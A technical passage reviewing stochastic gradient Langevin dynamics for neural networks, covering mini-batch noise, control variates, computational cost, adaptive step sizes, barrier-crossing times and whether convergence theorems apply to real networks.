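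They tested this on logistic regression with two weights and between 100 and 100,000 simulated data points, starting every chain at an estimate of the posterior mode. With exact gradients, the distance between the sample average and the mode fell as 1/N, but with SGLD and plain stochastic gradient descent it levelled off. Unlike in the Gaussian case, even the average was wrong. The loss rises faster on one side of the mode than on the other, so a wider distribution shifts towards the side where the loss rises more slowly.

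To keep up with N, η/b has to shrink as 1/N. Brosse and colleagues' preferred remedy reduces C instead, using control variates. Choose a reference point w* near the mode and compute its full gradient once. At each step, compute the gradient on the same mini-batch B at both w and w*, and use

g_B(w) − g_B(w*) + ∇L(w*)

This is still correct on average. When w is close to w*, the two mini-batch gradients have nearly the same error, and subtracting one from the other removes most of it. In the bowl, what remains comes from differences in curvature between examples. If those curvatures have variance K, the remaining error has variance K(w − w*)²/b. Since (w − w*)² averages about T/h, the ratio α becomes

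α = ηK/(2bh)

N and T no longer appear. With K = h = 1, η = 0.1 and b = 128, α falls from 19.5 to 0.0004. On a dataset of forest cover types, Brosse and colleagues confirmed that with control variates, the variance of the summed-loss gradient grows as N rather than N². At large N, SGLD and stochastic gradient descent gave nearly the same test loss, and SGLD with control variates did better.

A neural network's weights w rarely stay close enough to a reference point w* for subtracting the gradient there to reduce the variance. In the earlier example, a weight in a flat direction drifts by 0.05 in 625 steps, which over 10 million weights gives a distance of about 158. If the gradients at w and w* are no longer correlated, subtracting one from the other doubles the variance. One variant moves the reference point regularly, which requires a full pass through the data each time. Another stores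 the latest gradient for every example, or 500 billion numbers for this network. Brosse and colleagues note that both had been analysed in detail only for strongly log-concave posteriors, in which the loss curves upwards everywhere.

### Do mini-batches save computation?

Smaller batches may not reduce total computation if they require smaller steps. Nagapetyan, Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *The True Cost of SGLD*, concluded that they do not for strongly log-concave posteriors, based on the number of single-example gradients needed to reach a given accuracy. They argued that the error should be no larger than the posterior's width, about 1/sqrt(N), because otherwise one cannot trust the reported uncertainty. At that accuracy, the batch size has to grow in proportion to Nη, and the total is roughly N·log N gradients for every batch size, including the full dataset. With control variates,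 the total falls to about log N, not counting the search for the mode.

Two of the same researchers later revised this conclusion. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, call the earlier finding inaccurate and blame bounds that were too loose. For a root-mean-square error of δ, and leaving out constant factors, their costs are

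full gradients: R · (1/δ) · N

SGLD: R · max(1/δ, (1/b − 1/N)/δ²) · b

where R = max(1/(Nδ²), 1) · log(1/δ). The maximum in the SGLD formula compares the number of steps per unit of time that discretisation requires with the number that mini-batch noise requires.

For N = 50,000, b = 128 and δ = 0.01, R is log 100, or about 4.6. Discretisation requires 100 steps per unit of time and mini-batch noise requires 78, so SGLD needs 100. It then computes 4.6 × 100 × 128, or about 59,000, per-example gradients, while the full-gradient method computes 23 million. The ratio is N/b, about 390. According to the formulas, full gradients take less computation only if N is below 1/δ and b/N is below 1 − δN. For δ = 0.01, the first condition means fewer than 100 examples.

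Batch size matters in this calculation because discretisation determines the step size. Below a batch size of about 100, mini-batch noise determines it instead, and the total number of gradients stays at about 46,000 however small the batch. The total was also nearly flat in Majka and colleagues' own simulations with 100,000 data points, where batches of 20, 50 and 100 required 700,000, 680,000 and 730,000 gradients. The 2017 paper was therefore right that the total hardly depends on batch size when batches are small. The disagreement is about whether the total is also the same with full gradients.

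Much of that depends on the accuracy required. In a direction with h = 1, the posterior for 50,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.0045, less than half the tolerance of 0.01 in the worked example. One could meet that tolerance in one dimension by reporting the mode and not sampling at all. The simulations have a similar feature. They sample a one-dimensional Gaussian posterior, whose width follows from the stated variances, and the tolerance is 0.001 throughout. For the average of sin(x) with batches of 20, the results were:

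| Data points N | Tolerance ÷ posterior standard deviation | Cost with full gradients | Cost with SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 57 million | 240 million |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 56 million | 36 million |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 90 million | 0.7 million |
| 10 million | 26 | 6.9 billion | 0.4 million |

SGLD reduced computation a hundredfold or more only where the tolerance was wider than the posterior. With 1,000 points, where the tolerance was a quarter of the posterior's width, SGLD and full gradients needed similar amounts of computation, and for another test function full gradients needed less. Mini-batches save a great deal of computation if the aim is to reach the right region and average roughly over it. There is much weaker evidence that they reduce the computation needed to measure the posterior's width.

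The formulas also assume that every example's loss is strongly convex, so that following its gradient downhill pulls any two weight settings together at some minimum rate. This rate and the smoothness of the gradients must not depend on N, and the function to be averaged must not change too steeply. The estimate averages the end points of many independent runs, not the points along one chain. Neural networks fail the convexity condition. Even for the bowl, the ratio of 390 probably overstates SGLD's advantage, because the formula has the full-gradient chain take steps of order δ = 0.01, while steps of 0.1 already give the variance to within about 5%.

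### A separate step size for each weight

With one step size for all weights, the steepest and noisiest direction sets the limit and the flat directions move slowly. Preconditioning removes this constraint. Welling and Teh's version multiplies the gradient by a matrix M and gives the noise the matching covariance:

w ← w − ηM·g + sqrt(2ηT)·M^(1/2)·ξ

If M is diagonal, each weight has its own step size. A constant M leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged because it multiplies the downhill flow and the spreading flow by the same matrix, so they still cancel. If M is close to the inverse of the curvature and C ≈ h, all directions reach the sampling threshold together. Five passes through the data at α = 0.1 are then enough for every direction, not just the steepest.

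The 2016 paper by Li and others, whose noise error came up earlier, brought this idea to neural networks. It took M from RMSProp's running average, which changes as the weights move, so the flows no longer cancel. In one dimension, let r(w) be the factor that multiplies the step size at w. The total flow is

−r·p·L′ − T·(r·p)′

and it is zero when r·p is proportional to exp(−L/T). The chain therefore samples the density exp(−L/T)/r(w) instead of exp(−L/T). If the steps are ten times larger in a flat region than in a steep one, the flat region gets only a tenth of its proper share of the samples, because the chain crosses it faster.

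Adding T·r′(w) to the drift restores the right distribution. With many weights, the i-th component of the correction is T Σ_j ∂M_ij/∂w_j. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang, 2025) explains that most practical methods omit this term because it requires second derivatives of the loss. Taking M from a slow running average makes the term smaller, but some bias remains unless M is nearly constant where most of the posterior mass lies. (The paper prints the one-dimensional bias with the factor inverted, but setting the flow to zero gives the version above.) A simple precaution is to estimate M during a warm-up period and then freeze it, since a constant M needs no correction.

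Rajpal and colleagues avoid the correction in another way. Their method, SA-SGLD, uses one step size for all weights but changes it during the run, shrinking it when a running average of the squared gradient norm is high. Scaling every weight's step by the same factor r(w) multiplies the sampled density by 1/r(w), however many weights there are. Weighting each sample by its step size cancels this bias. Welling and Teh used the same weighted average for decreasing steps. Discretisation still leaves an error proportional to the step size.

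They tested SA-SGLD on MNIST with a three-layer network and batches of 100. With a Gaussian prior, its accuracy was about the same as plain SGLD's (95.25% against 95.23%). With a horseshoe prior, which pulls most weights strongly towards zero and leaves a few large, SA-SGLD reduced the test loss from 0.086 to 0.080 and raised accuracy from 98.03% to 98.12%, both small gains. The clearer benefit was stability, as plain SGLD broke down at step sizes between 0.45 and 0.55 while SA-SGLD still worked at an average step of 0.5. However, SA-SGLD uses the same step size in every direction, so it can't adjust for differences in curvature between them, and it doesn't correct for the extra temperature from mini-batches.

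Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, do control that extra temperature. Their sampler uses momentum and gives each weight an artificial mass that determines how strongly it responds to gradients and noise. The method measures the variance of the mini-batch noise for each weight and sets the masses so that this variance is a small fraction of the total noise variance, 3% in their validation runs. It then reduces the variance of the injected noise by the same amount, much as Vollmer and colleagues proposed. It repeats the measurement at intervals and raises the mass of any weight whose mini-batch noise exceeds the limit. The subtraction ignores correlations between weights, but at such a low fraction the correlations in the total noise were indistinguishable from those of independent noise.

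To check the samples, they ran hybrid Monte Carlo, a sampler with full gradients and an accept-reject test, on a network of 11,160 weights. Over a range of temperatures, the two methods agreed to within about 2% on average loss, weight norm and training error. Both started from the same trained networks, so the comparison tests sampling near known solutions, not finding new ones. On small networks, hybrid Monte Carlo moved through weight space faster because a graphics card can process the full dataset in parallel. On a network with about a million weights, hybrid Monte Carlo hardly moved, while the new method moved as far as expected at equilibrium. The batches were 1% of the training set, or about 50,000 examples for the largest network, so these results do not directly apply to batches of 128.

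Some methods with similar names are not samplers. *Adaptively Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Bhardwaj, 2019) describes a method that adds noise with a non-zero mean, and adds more of it to weights whose gradients vary more. The aim was faster training on CIFAR-10, and the method has no known target distribution.

### A procedure

The following steps assume plain SGLD with a fixed T.

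1. Run the chain at the intended temperature for a while, then estimate C from single-example gradients. Gradients at a fully trained minimum can be close to zero and give too low a value. In a large network, use the largest variance in any direction, not the average per weight. An estimate of this maximum from one mini-batch tends to be too high, which errs on the safe side.

2. Choose η = 2bαT/C, with α = 0.1 as a starting point. With C = 1, b = 128 and T = 1/50,000, this gives 0.0005. Also check that η times the largest curvature is no more than about 0.1. If the resulting η makes the run too long, increase the batch, use a constant preconditioner or accept a higher temperature and report it.

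3. Run K steps at η and 2K steps at η/2, so that both chains cover the same amount of continuous time. Repeat each run with several random seeds, and compare the quantity the run is meant to deliver, such as the average loss or a predicted probability. Averages of the weights themselves are a poor choice, since they can be right while the spread is wrong.

4. If the two results differ by more than the variation between seeds, halve η again.

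When the bias is proportional to η, the difference between the runs at η and η/2 equals the bias that remains at η/2. In the bowl with h = 1, the sampled variance is 1.098 times the correct value at η = 0.0005 and 1.049 times at η = 0.00025. Doubling the second number and subtracting the first gives 1.000. This extrapolation is safe only if a third run at η/4 confirms that the difference between successive runs halves. If the difference shrinks by only about 30%, the bias is proportional to sqrt(η), and the bias that remains at η/4 is about 2.4 times the latest difference.

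Majka and colleagues choose the step size automatically by running 1,000 pairs of chains, with steps η and η/2 and linked random numbers within each pair. They halve η until the mean squared distance between the end points is below δ²/2. This works when the loss brings nearby chains closer together. In a network, two linked chains can drift apart even if both sample correctly, so comparing averages is safer than comparing end points.

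Doubling the batch size at the same η shows which error is responsible, because it halves the mini-batch error without changing the discretisation error. Neither test can show that the chain has explored enough. Two chains that start from the same trained network may give similar results because both have stayed near it, so some runs should start from independently trained networks.

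## How long exploration takes on general non-convex losses

A chain that starts in one valley of the loss may need an impractical number of steps to reach another, because the time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier between them divided by the temperature. Proven bounds on running time depend heavily on the goal. Sampling the whole Gibbs distribution takes at least as long as escaping the deepest trap, while reaching some acceptable region can be much faster.

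### Crossing a barrier

Take a valley whose lowest exit is a pass at height Δ above its floor. Under the Gibbs distribution, the density at the pass is exp(−Δ/T) times the density at the floor, so the chain reaches the pass only rarely. In one dimension and for small T, the Eyring–Kramers formula gives the mean escape time:

(2π / sqrt(h·h′)) · exp(Δ/T)

Here h is the curvature at the floor and h′ is the size of the downward curvature at the pass. Dividing the time by η gives the number of steps.

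Suppose the barrier Δ is 0.01 in mean loss. At the posterior temperature for 50,000 examples, Δ/T is 500, and exp(500) is about 10^217. At T = 0.0004, roughly the temperature that mini-batch noise produced in the earlier example with η = 0.1 and b = 128, the exponent falls to 25. With h = h′ = 1, escape still takes about 4.5 trillion steps. Crossing a barrier of 0.002 at the same temperature takes about 9,300 steps.

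Under the same conditions, a million steps are enough to cross a barrier of about 10T. A thousand times as many steps can cross a barrier only 7T higher, so raising the temperature helps far more than adding steps.

With many weights, the factor in front of the exponential also depends on how wide the valley and the pass are. If the curvature is 1% higher at the pass than in the valley in each of 10 million directions, this factor alone is about exp(50,000). A low pass can therefore be almost impossible to find if it is narrow.

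The same exponential holds for gradient descent with noisy gradients. In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) proved upper and lower bounds with matching exponents for the mean time to reach the global minimum at a small, constant step size η. For Gaussian gradient noise of variance σ² per weight, the time grows as exp(2Δ/(ησ²)), which equals exp(Δ/T) because this noise gives T = ησ²/2. Δ is the depth of the worst trap the run can fall into before reaching the global minimum, even if that trap is off the direct route. The exponential disappears only if every local minimum is global.

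They checked this on a function with two weights and three valleys. Runs started in the middle valley, between the global minimum and a trap deeper than the starting valley. Over 500 runs at each step size, the number of steps to reach the global minimum grew exponentially with 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted the results with an R² of 0.97. The running times formed two clusters because some runs went straight to the global minimum and others fell into the trap first. The mean running time can therefore be much longer than that of a typical run.

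### The Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky bound

Raginsky and colleagues bounded the expected loss of SGLD on new data after k steps, relative to the lowest that any weights could achieve. Their main assumptions are:

- **Smoothness.** Between two weight settings, the gradient of each example's loss ℓ changes by at most M times their distance.
- **Dissipativity.** Far from the origin, descent pulls the weights back inwards. Formally, w·∇ℓ(w) ≥ m‖w‖² − c for some m > 0 and c ≥ 0.
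- **Bounded gradient variance.** The mean squared error of the mini-batch gradient is at most 2δ(M²‖w‖² + B²), where B limits the gradient at w = 0. For batches drawn with replacement, δ = 1/b.

The losses must also be non-negative and bounded at w = 0, and the starting distribution must have thin tails. Weight decay γ ensures dissipativity if the gradient of the rest of the loss never exceeds K in length. All stationary points then lie within K/γ of the origin (2,000 for K = 1 and γ = 0.0005), but there can be any number of them. Networks can violate the smoothness and bounded-gradient conditions even with weight decay.

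The proof splits the excess loss into three parts: the difference in loss on new data between SGLD's weights and an exact draw from the Gibbs distribution, the generalisation gap of that draw, and the amount by which the draw's training loss exceeds the minimum. Only the first part depends on the algorithm.

To bound that difference, the proof compares SGLD with the Langevin diffusion over a time t = kη. The distance between them grows at most in proportion to t·(δ^(1/4) + η^(1/4)), whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially with t. The diffusion approaches the Gibbs distribution exponentially fast, so one can choose t long enough for it to converge, and then η small enough for SGLD to stay close to it until then.

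The generalisation gap is small because the Gibbs distribution is stable. Replacing one of the N training examples moves the distribution by a distance of order 1/N, so the loss on an example hardly depends on whether it was in the training set. Finally, a Gaussian approximation around the minimum bounds the excess training loss of a Gibbs draw by dT times a logarithmic factor, as mentioned earlier.

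With β = 1/T, the excess loss on new data is at most a constant times

β(β+d)²/λ* · (δ^(1/4)·log(1/ε) + ε) + (β+d)²/(λ*N) + d·log(β+1)/β

provided that

η ≤ (ε / log(1/ε))⁴ and k ≥ constant · β(β+d)/(λ*ε⁴) · log⁵(1/ε)

The constants include factors from the assumptions. The accuracy parameter ε controls how closely SGLD follows the diffusion, and λ* measures how easily the diffusion moves between regions. λ* is the smallest possible ratio of the average of ‖∇g‖² to the average of g², over all training sets and all functions g of the weights whose average is zero, with all averages taken under the Gibbs distribution.

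λ* can be tiny when the loss has two valleys. Let g be positive in one valley, negative in the other and nearly constant within each. Its gradient is then large only near the pass between them, where the Gibbs distribution has very little mass, so the ratio is exponentially small in Δ/T. The spectral gap, Tλ*, is the rate at which the diffusion loses its dependence on its starting point. In a single bowl of curvature h, λ* is h/T and the spectral gap is h.

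For general losses, Raginsky and colleagues showed only that 1/λ* is at most exponential in β + d. They note that the exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when the loss has several minima, but special structure can remove the dependence on d.

Even without barriers, the bound is not useful for a large network. The following values use d = 10 million, β = N = 50,000, ε = 0.1 and b = 128. They leave out the hidden constants and set λ* to 1, a very optimistic choice for a loss with several valleys.

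| Term | Source of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β(β+d)²·ε/λ* | finite steps and running time | 5 × 10^17 |
| β(β+d)²·δ^(1/4)·log(1/ε)/λ* | mini-batches | 3 × 10^18 |
| (β+d)²/(λ*N) | generalisation gap of a Gibbs draw | 2 × 10^9 |
| d·log(β+1)/β | excess training loss of a Gibbs draw | 2,164 |

All four values are far above 2.3, the loss from guessing among ten classes. ε is not the error in the loss. Even ε = 0.1 requires η below about 0.0000036 and about 3 × 10^17 steps. Reducing the first term to 1 would require ε near 2 × 10^−19 and η below 10^−81.

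The theorem also requires ε to be below m/(4M²). With M = 1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the paper's choice of m is 0.00025, so ε must be below about 0.00006. This rules out ε = 0.1 and limits η to about 2 × 10^−21.

Reducing ε lengthens the run, which makes the mini-batch term slightly larger because gradient errors accumulate in the bound. Raginsky and colleagues suggest a batch size of at least 1/η to compensate. At η = 0.0000036, that is about 280,000 examples, more than five times the size of the training set. The growth of the mini-batch term comes from the proof and need not occur in practice. In the quadratic bowl, mini-batch noise adds a fixed amount of variance regardless of how long the run is.

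The last term comes from the temperature, and no amount of computation removes it. Because the bound depends exponentially on β, Raginsky and colleagues suggest choosing β of order log N. With N = 50,000, that gives T of about 0.09, and the last term rises to about 2.3 million. Making it small would require far fewer weights or a much lower temperature, but lowering the temperature makes barriers harder to cross.

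They also consider smoothing the loss by averaging exp(−L/T) over nearby weights with a Gaussian of width s, restricted to a ball of radius R. The resulting bound on 1/λ* does not depend on d, but it contains exp(4R²/s²). This factor is small only if s is comparable to R, and smoothing over that distance would also blur the valleys one wants to tell apart.

### The time to reach a good region

Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2018), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bounded the hitting time, which is the number of steps until the chain first enters a target set U. They studied hitting rather than mixing because the chain can lower the training loss without mixing, which would also require it to leave good valleys and visit every region in the right proportion.

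Their bound depends on a restricted Cheeger constant, C. This is the smallest value, over all sets A outside the target, of the Gibbs probability in a thin shell around A, per unit of thickness, divided by the probability of A. C is small if some pocket outside the target holds a lot of probability but has little around its edge, because the chain can get stuck there. The number of steps is at most a polynomial in the dimension and other constants, divided by min(1, C)⁴.

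A simple argument by Chen, Du and Tong (2019), in *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, shows why some targets are easy to reach. As explained earlier, the gradient lowers the expected loss at the rate ‖∇L‖², while the noise raises it at the rate T·tr(H). Suppose the trace is at most S. While the gradient is longer than r, the loss falls on average by at least r² − TS per unit of time. If the loss cannot go below zero, the mean time until the gradient first becomes shorter than r is at most

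L(w₀) / (r² − TS)

where w₀ is the starting point. For T = 0.00002, S = 250, r = 0.1 and a starting loss of 2.3, this is 460 units of time, or about 4,600 steps at η = 0.1 if discretisation error is ignored.

Noise only slows this part of the search, since the loss falls faster when T is zero. It helps at saddle points. Zhang and colleagues proved that SGLD takes polynomial time to reach an approximate local minimum, meaning a point where the gradient norm is less than r and no direction has curvature below −sqrt(r). Full mixing may still take exponential time.

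However, this theorem requires a very low temperature. When the other constants are 1, T can be at most about r²/S⁵ (up to a logarithmic factor), where S now bounds the sum of the absolute curvatures. With r = 0.1, the limit is 10^−7 for S = 10 and 3 × 10^−16 for S = 500, both below the posterior temperature of 0.00002. Chen and colleagues obtained tighter bounds and allowed the step size to decrease during the run. Under suitable conditions, their bound on the time to reach a small gradient does not depend on the dimension.

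SGLD running on a loss with small bumps finds the approximate local minima of a nearby smooth loss almost as quickly as if it ran on the smooth one. This is because if two losses differ by at most ν everywhere, their restricted Cheeger constants differ by at most a factor of exp(2ν/T). For ν = T, the bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of at most e⁸, or about 3,000. The barrier formula also measures bump height relative to T, since a barrier of height T multiplies the escape time by e.

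This account explains SGLD's exploration better because it shows which obstacles matter without requiring the chain to mix. SGLD passes over bumps of about height T and gets stuck behind barriers many times higher. At the posterior temperature, a bump of height T changes the loss summed over the training set by only one unit. The earlier barrier of 0.01 is 500 times that height, so SGLD would get stuck behind it.

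The random choice of training examples is one source of bumps. If single-example losses have a standard deviation of 1, the training loss on 50,000 examples typically differs from the expected loss on new data by about 1/sqrt(50,000), or 0.0045. That is 224 times the posterior temperature, so sampling from the posterior does not smooth out differences of this size. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory does not cover models that fit their training data far better than new data, because the two losses are then too far apart.

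They applied the theory to linear classifiers trained to minimise the number of mistakes. This loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is no use to plain gradient descent, and they ran SGLD on a smoothed version. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, they proved that SGLD comes close to the best classifier in polynomial time, even if labels near the decision boundary are random. The guarantee requires at least on the order of d⁴/(q²a⁴) examples, where d is the input dimension, a is the allowed excess error and q measures how informative the labels are. With d = 10, q = 1 and a = 0.1, this is 100 million examples, ignoring constant factors.

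The algorithm in the proof differs from ordinary SGLD. It starts at a uniformly random point in a bounded region and rejects any move that is too long or leaves the region. It also returns the iterate with the lowest loss, which requires evaluating the full training loss at every step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that returning the best iterate may be unnecessary in practice. The general guarantee is only that the loss will be no higher than at the worst approximate local minimum, so the result may still be poor.

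The steps must also be very small. Zhang and colleagues argue that mini-batch noise alone is too weak to escape local minima, because it shrinks faster than injected noise as η falls. Their argument holds for small enough η, but at ordinary learning rates mini-batch noise is often stronger than injected noise, as in the earlier example.

For some purposes the question is how to stay out of a region. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, considers weights that would make a model behave dangerously. The main result does not concern hitting times. It bounds the probability of being in a bad region A at a given time t. For strongly convex losses in continuous time, with minimum curvature m, this probability is at most

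π(A) + sqrt(χ²·π(A))·exp(−mt)

where π(A) is the Gibbs probability of A and χ² measures how far the starting distribution is from the Gibbs distribution. The second term can be large at first. In general, it becomes negligible only after a time of order d.

In one of Oberman's examples, L = ½w², T = 1 and the chain starts at w = 10. The region from 4 to 6 has a Gibbs probability of about 0.00003, but at t = log 2 the chain is inside it with a probability of about 75%. The chain passes through the region with probability 1, because a continuous path from 10 towards 0 has to cross it. The bound therefore cannot rule out a brief visit. It also applies only to dangerous weights with a noticeably higher loss than the minimum, so it gives no protection against a deceptive model with low loss.

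### Faster rates with the same barriers

Later work greatly reduced the number of steps in these bounds, but no general result removed the exponential dependence on d. *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) analysed the discrete chain directly instead of following the diffusion. With full gradients, this reduced the number of steps from d/(λ*ε⁴) to d/(λε), where λ is the spectral gap of the discrete chain. For general losses, λ can still be as small as e^(−d). With mini-batches, the paper's error bound still grows with the length of the run.

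Zou, Xu and Gu (2020), in *Faster Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Non-Log-Concave Sampling*, removed the need for very large batches. They compared SGLD with a hypothetical version that includes an accept-reject test. Their bound contains an ordinary Cheeger constant ρ, which, unlike the restricted one, also covers regions around good minima.

| Analysis | Mini-batch gradients needed, without constants and logarithms | Meaning of ε |
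|---|---|---|
| Raginsky and colleagues | d⁹/(λ*⁵ε⁸) | expected loss compared with a Gibbs draw |
| Xu and colleagues | d⁷/(λ⁵ε⁵) | expected loss compared with a Gibbs draw |
| Zou and colleagues | d⁴β²/(ρ⁴ε²) | largest error in the probability of any event |

In general, the Cheeger constant ρ can also be exponentially small in the dimension d. For mixtures of strongly log-concave distributions, Zou and colleagues cite a lower bound on ρ that shrinks only polynomially with d. But ρ is tiny for two narrow Gaussians far apart, even in one dimension, so such a bound can help only if the components are not too far apart.

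Barriers are only part of the problem. With ρ = 1, ε = 0.1, b = 128 and the same d and β as before, the formulas of Zou and colleagues give a step size of about 3 × 10^−31 and about 10^42 steps. This step count is an upper bound, and SGLD may need far fewer steps, but the bound can't justify a run of any practical length.

In *Nonasymptotic estimates for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics under local conditions*, Zhang, Akyildiz and colleagues (2019) weakened the conditions on the gradients and proved a bound whose error does not grow with the number of steps. The required number of steps still contains exp(constant·d/β), and d/β is 200 in the running example. The number also grows as the diffusion's convergence rate falls, so barriers still add as many steps as before.

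Special structure can avoid the problem. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) covers networks scaled so that their weights barely move during training and their outputs depend almost linearly on the weights. The expected excess loss falls exponentially with time until a certain matrix of output gradients becomes degenerate. The result concerns fitting the data with weights close to their starting point and does not show that SGLD can cross barriers.

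### Changing the temperature during the run

Lower bounds for a fixed temperature do not automatically apply when the temperature falls during the run. *Mechanisms for Quantum Advantage in Global Optimization of Nonconvex Functions* (2025) suggested that decaying the learning rate without knowledge of the loss's structure should not change the scaling of the exploration time. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proved that such decay can change the scaling for one class of functions.

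A block-separable loss is one that, after a rotation, becomes a sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables. On some of these losses, noisy gradient descent with a fixed small step needs time exponential in the dimension d to get within ε of the minimum. With a suitable decay schedule, which can be chosen without knowing the blocks, it succeeds with probability at least 2/3 in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

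A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each of d one-variable blocks has a good valley and a bad one whose floor is higher by D, with a barrier of height Δ to cross when leaving the bad valley. If the temperature T is fixed, an average excess loss of ε requires T to be about 2ε/d, so crossing one barrier takes time of about exp(Δd/(2ε)).

With slow cooling over a time t, blocks keep crossing until T falls to about Δ/log t. Each block is then in its bad valley with probability about exp(−D/T), or t^(−D/Δ), so getting nearly all d blocks right takes about d^(Δ/D) units of time. With 1,000 blocks and a barrier Δ twice as high as D, that is a million.

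The proof shows that each stage gives the next, colder one a good starting distribution. The result follows from conditions on the loss alone when Langevin updates have separate temperature and step-size schedules. Stochastic gradient descent controls both with one learning rate, so Ozgul and colleagues need an extra assumption linking the discrete chain to the diffusion. They point out that no schedule can work in polynomial time on all non-convex functions, because global optimisation is NP-hard. The weights of a neural network interact, so its loss is not generally block-separable.

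Another option is to explore at one fixed temperature and then switch off the noise. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, run R independent Langevin processes, keep the lowest-loss state from any of them and follow plain gradient descent from there. Suppose every point outside the best valley is at least a above the global minimum. For barriers of height E and a failure probability p, the exploration time summed over all runs is roughly

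R · exp(E·log(1/p) / (aR))

The method fails only if all R runs fail, so each run can use R times the temperature that a single run would need. With E = 2a and p = 10^−9, one run takes about 10^18 units of time, while three take about 3 million in total. The approximation requires R to be much smaller than log(1/p), so one cannot keep adding runs until the exponential vanishes. Gradient descent then adds a time that grows only with log(1/ε). In the corresponding estimate for classical simulated annealing, ε replaces a and there is only one run, so high accuracy makes the time exponentially longer.

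Kontoyiannis and Meyn warn that these low-temperature formulas can obscure long exploration times in high dimensions. The best valley can be identified by its loss only if the typical excess loss in a quadratic valley, dT/2, is smaller than a. With d = 10 million and a = 0.01, T must be below about 2 × 10^−9. A barrier of 0.01 then gives an exponent of 5 million.

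## Whether the guarantees hold for neural networks

Most convergence theorems for SGLD, including the one by Raginsky and colleagues, do not apply to ordinary neural networks, because the gradient of a network's loss can grow too fast as the weights grow. For the same reason, plain SGLD with a fixed step size may have no long-run distribution, although the chain can behave well for a very long time. Some newer theorems cover networks, but the strongest of them requires billions of hidden units near the posterior temperature.

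### Testing the assumptions on two weights

Hitchcock and Hoogland argue this point in *From Global to Local* using deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row and have no activation functions. They prove that with K layers and squared error, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2K in the weights. The gradient therefore grows in some directions like the weights raised to the power 2K − 1.

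The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, and one training example with input 1 and target 1:

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Smoothness requires the curvature to be bounded, but the curvature along w₁ is w₂², which can be arbitrarily large. The perfect fits lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across it is w₁² + w₂², which grows without limit as either weight grows. Gradient descent is stable only if η times the curvature is below 2, so at η = 0.1 every perfect fit with w₁² + w₂² above 20 is unstable. A smaller η raises this threshold but does not remove it.

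Dissipativity also fails. Here w·∇L = 2w₁w₂(w₁w₂ − 1), which is zero whenever w₂ = 0, so the gradient does not pull a large w₁ back toward the origin. The valley is so long that exp(−L/T) has infinite total mass, so without a prior there is no Gibbs distribution to sample from. Weight decay γ solves both problems, because it adds γ‖w‖² to w·∇L and the rest is never below −½. The same argument works for squared error with K linear layers, or with bias-free layers of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It does not work for every network, because the gradient can grow so fast that quadratic weight decay cannot restore dissipativity and a higher-order penalty is necessary, as Lovas, Lytras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Taming neural networks with TUSLA*.

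The theorem of Raginsky and colleagues also requires that the variance of the mini-batch gradient grow no faster than ‖w‖². If the two-weight network is trained on several examples with different inputs, each example's gradient is cubic in the weights, so the variance across examples grows as the sixth power. Weight decay does not change this variance, because it adds the same term to every example's gradient.

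The proofs by Teh and others for shrinking steps, and by Vollmer and colleagues for fixed steps, use a different condition. They need a function V(w) ≥ 1 with bounded second derivatives such that

‖∇V‖² + ‖∇log π‖² ≤ constant · V

where π is the target density. Because its second derivatives are bounded, V can grow at most as ‖w‖², so the gradient of log π can grow at most linearly. That rules out deep linear networks with two or more layers.

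Changing the activation function does not generally help. *Non-asymptotic estimates for TUSLA algorithm for non-convex learning* (2021) gives the same reason that results assuming linear growth do not cover ReLU networks. The gradient of a ReLU network also jumps where a unit switches on or off, so smoothness fails even for small weights. With normalisation layers, if rescaling some weights leaves the output unchanged, the gradient grows without limit as those weights shrink towards zero.

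The direct cause of the failure is how the loss grows far from the minimum, although Hitchcock and Hoogland attribute it to degenerate minima. The function w⁴/(1 + w²) has a degenerate minimum at zero, yet its gradient grows only linearly and its curvature is bounded. In deep linear networks, multiplying layers together produces both the degenerate minima and the growth that causes the failure.

### How one step can send the chain to infinity

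Take L = w⁴/4 with a single weight. Without noise, the update is

w ← w − ηw³ = w(1 − ηw²)

If |w| is larger than sqrt(2/η), the step overshoots zero and leaves the weight further from zero than before. At η = 0.1 this threshold is 4.47. A weight that starts at 4 moves to −2.4, then to −1.0, and keeps shrinking towards zero. A weight that starts at 5 moves to −7.5, then to 34.7, −4,139 and about 7 billion.

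The continuous-time process does not have this problem. Roberts and Tweedie (1996), in *Exponential convergence of Langevin distributions and their discrete approximations*, studied one-dimensional densities with tails like exp(−c|w|^p). The Langevin diffusion converges exponentially fast if p is at least 1, which includes this loss, where p = 4. The discretised chain can still fail at any fixed step size, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and eventually produces a large enough push.

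At T = 1 and η = 0.1, the chain needs a noise draw ten standard deviations from zero to cross the threshold from the minimum in one step, which has a probability of about 10^−23. Crossing through several smaller draws in a row is more likely, but still too rare to expect in a million steps. At η = 0.5, a draw of two standard deviations is enough, and the chain soon diverges. At the posterior temperature for 50,000 examples and η = 0.1, the threshold is more than 2,000 standard deviations away.

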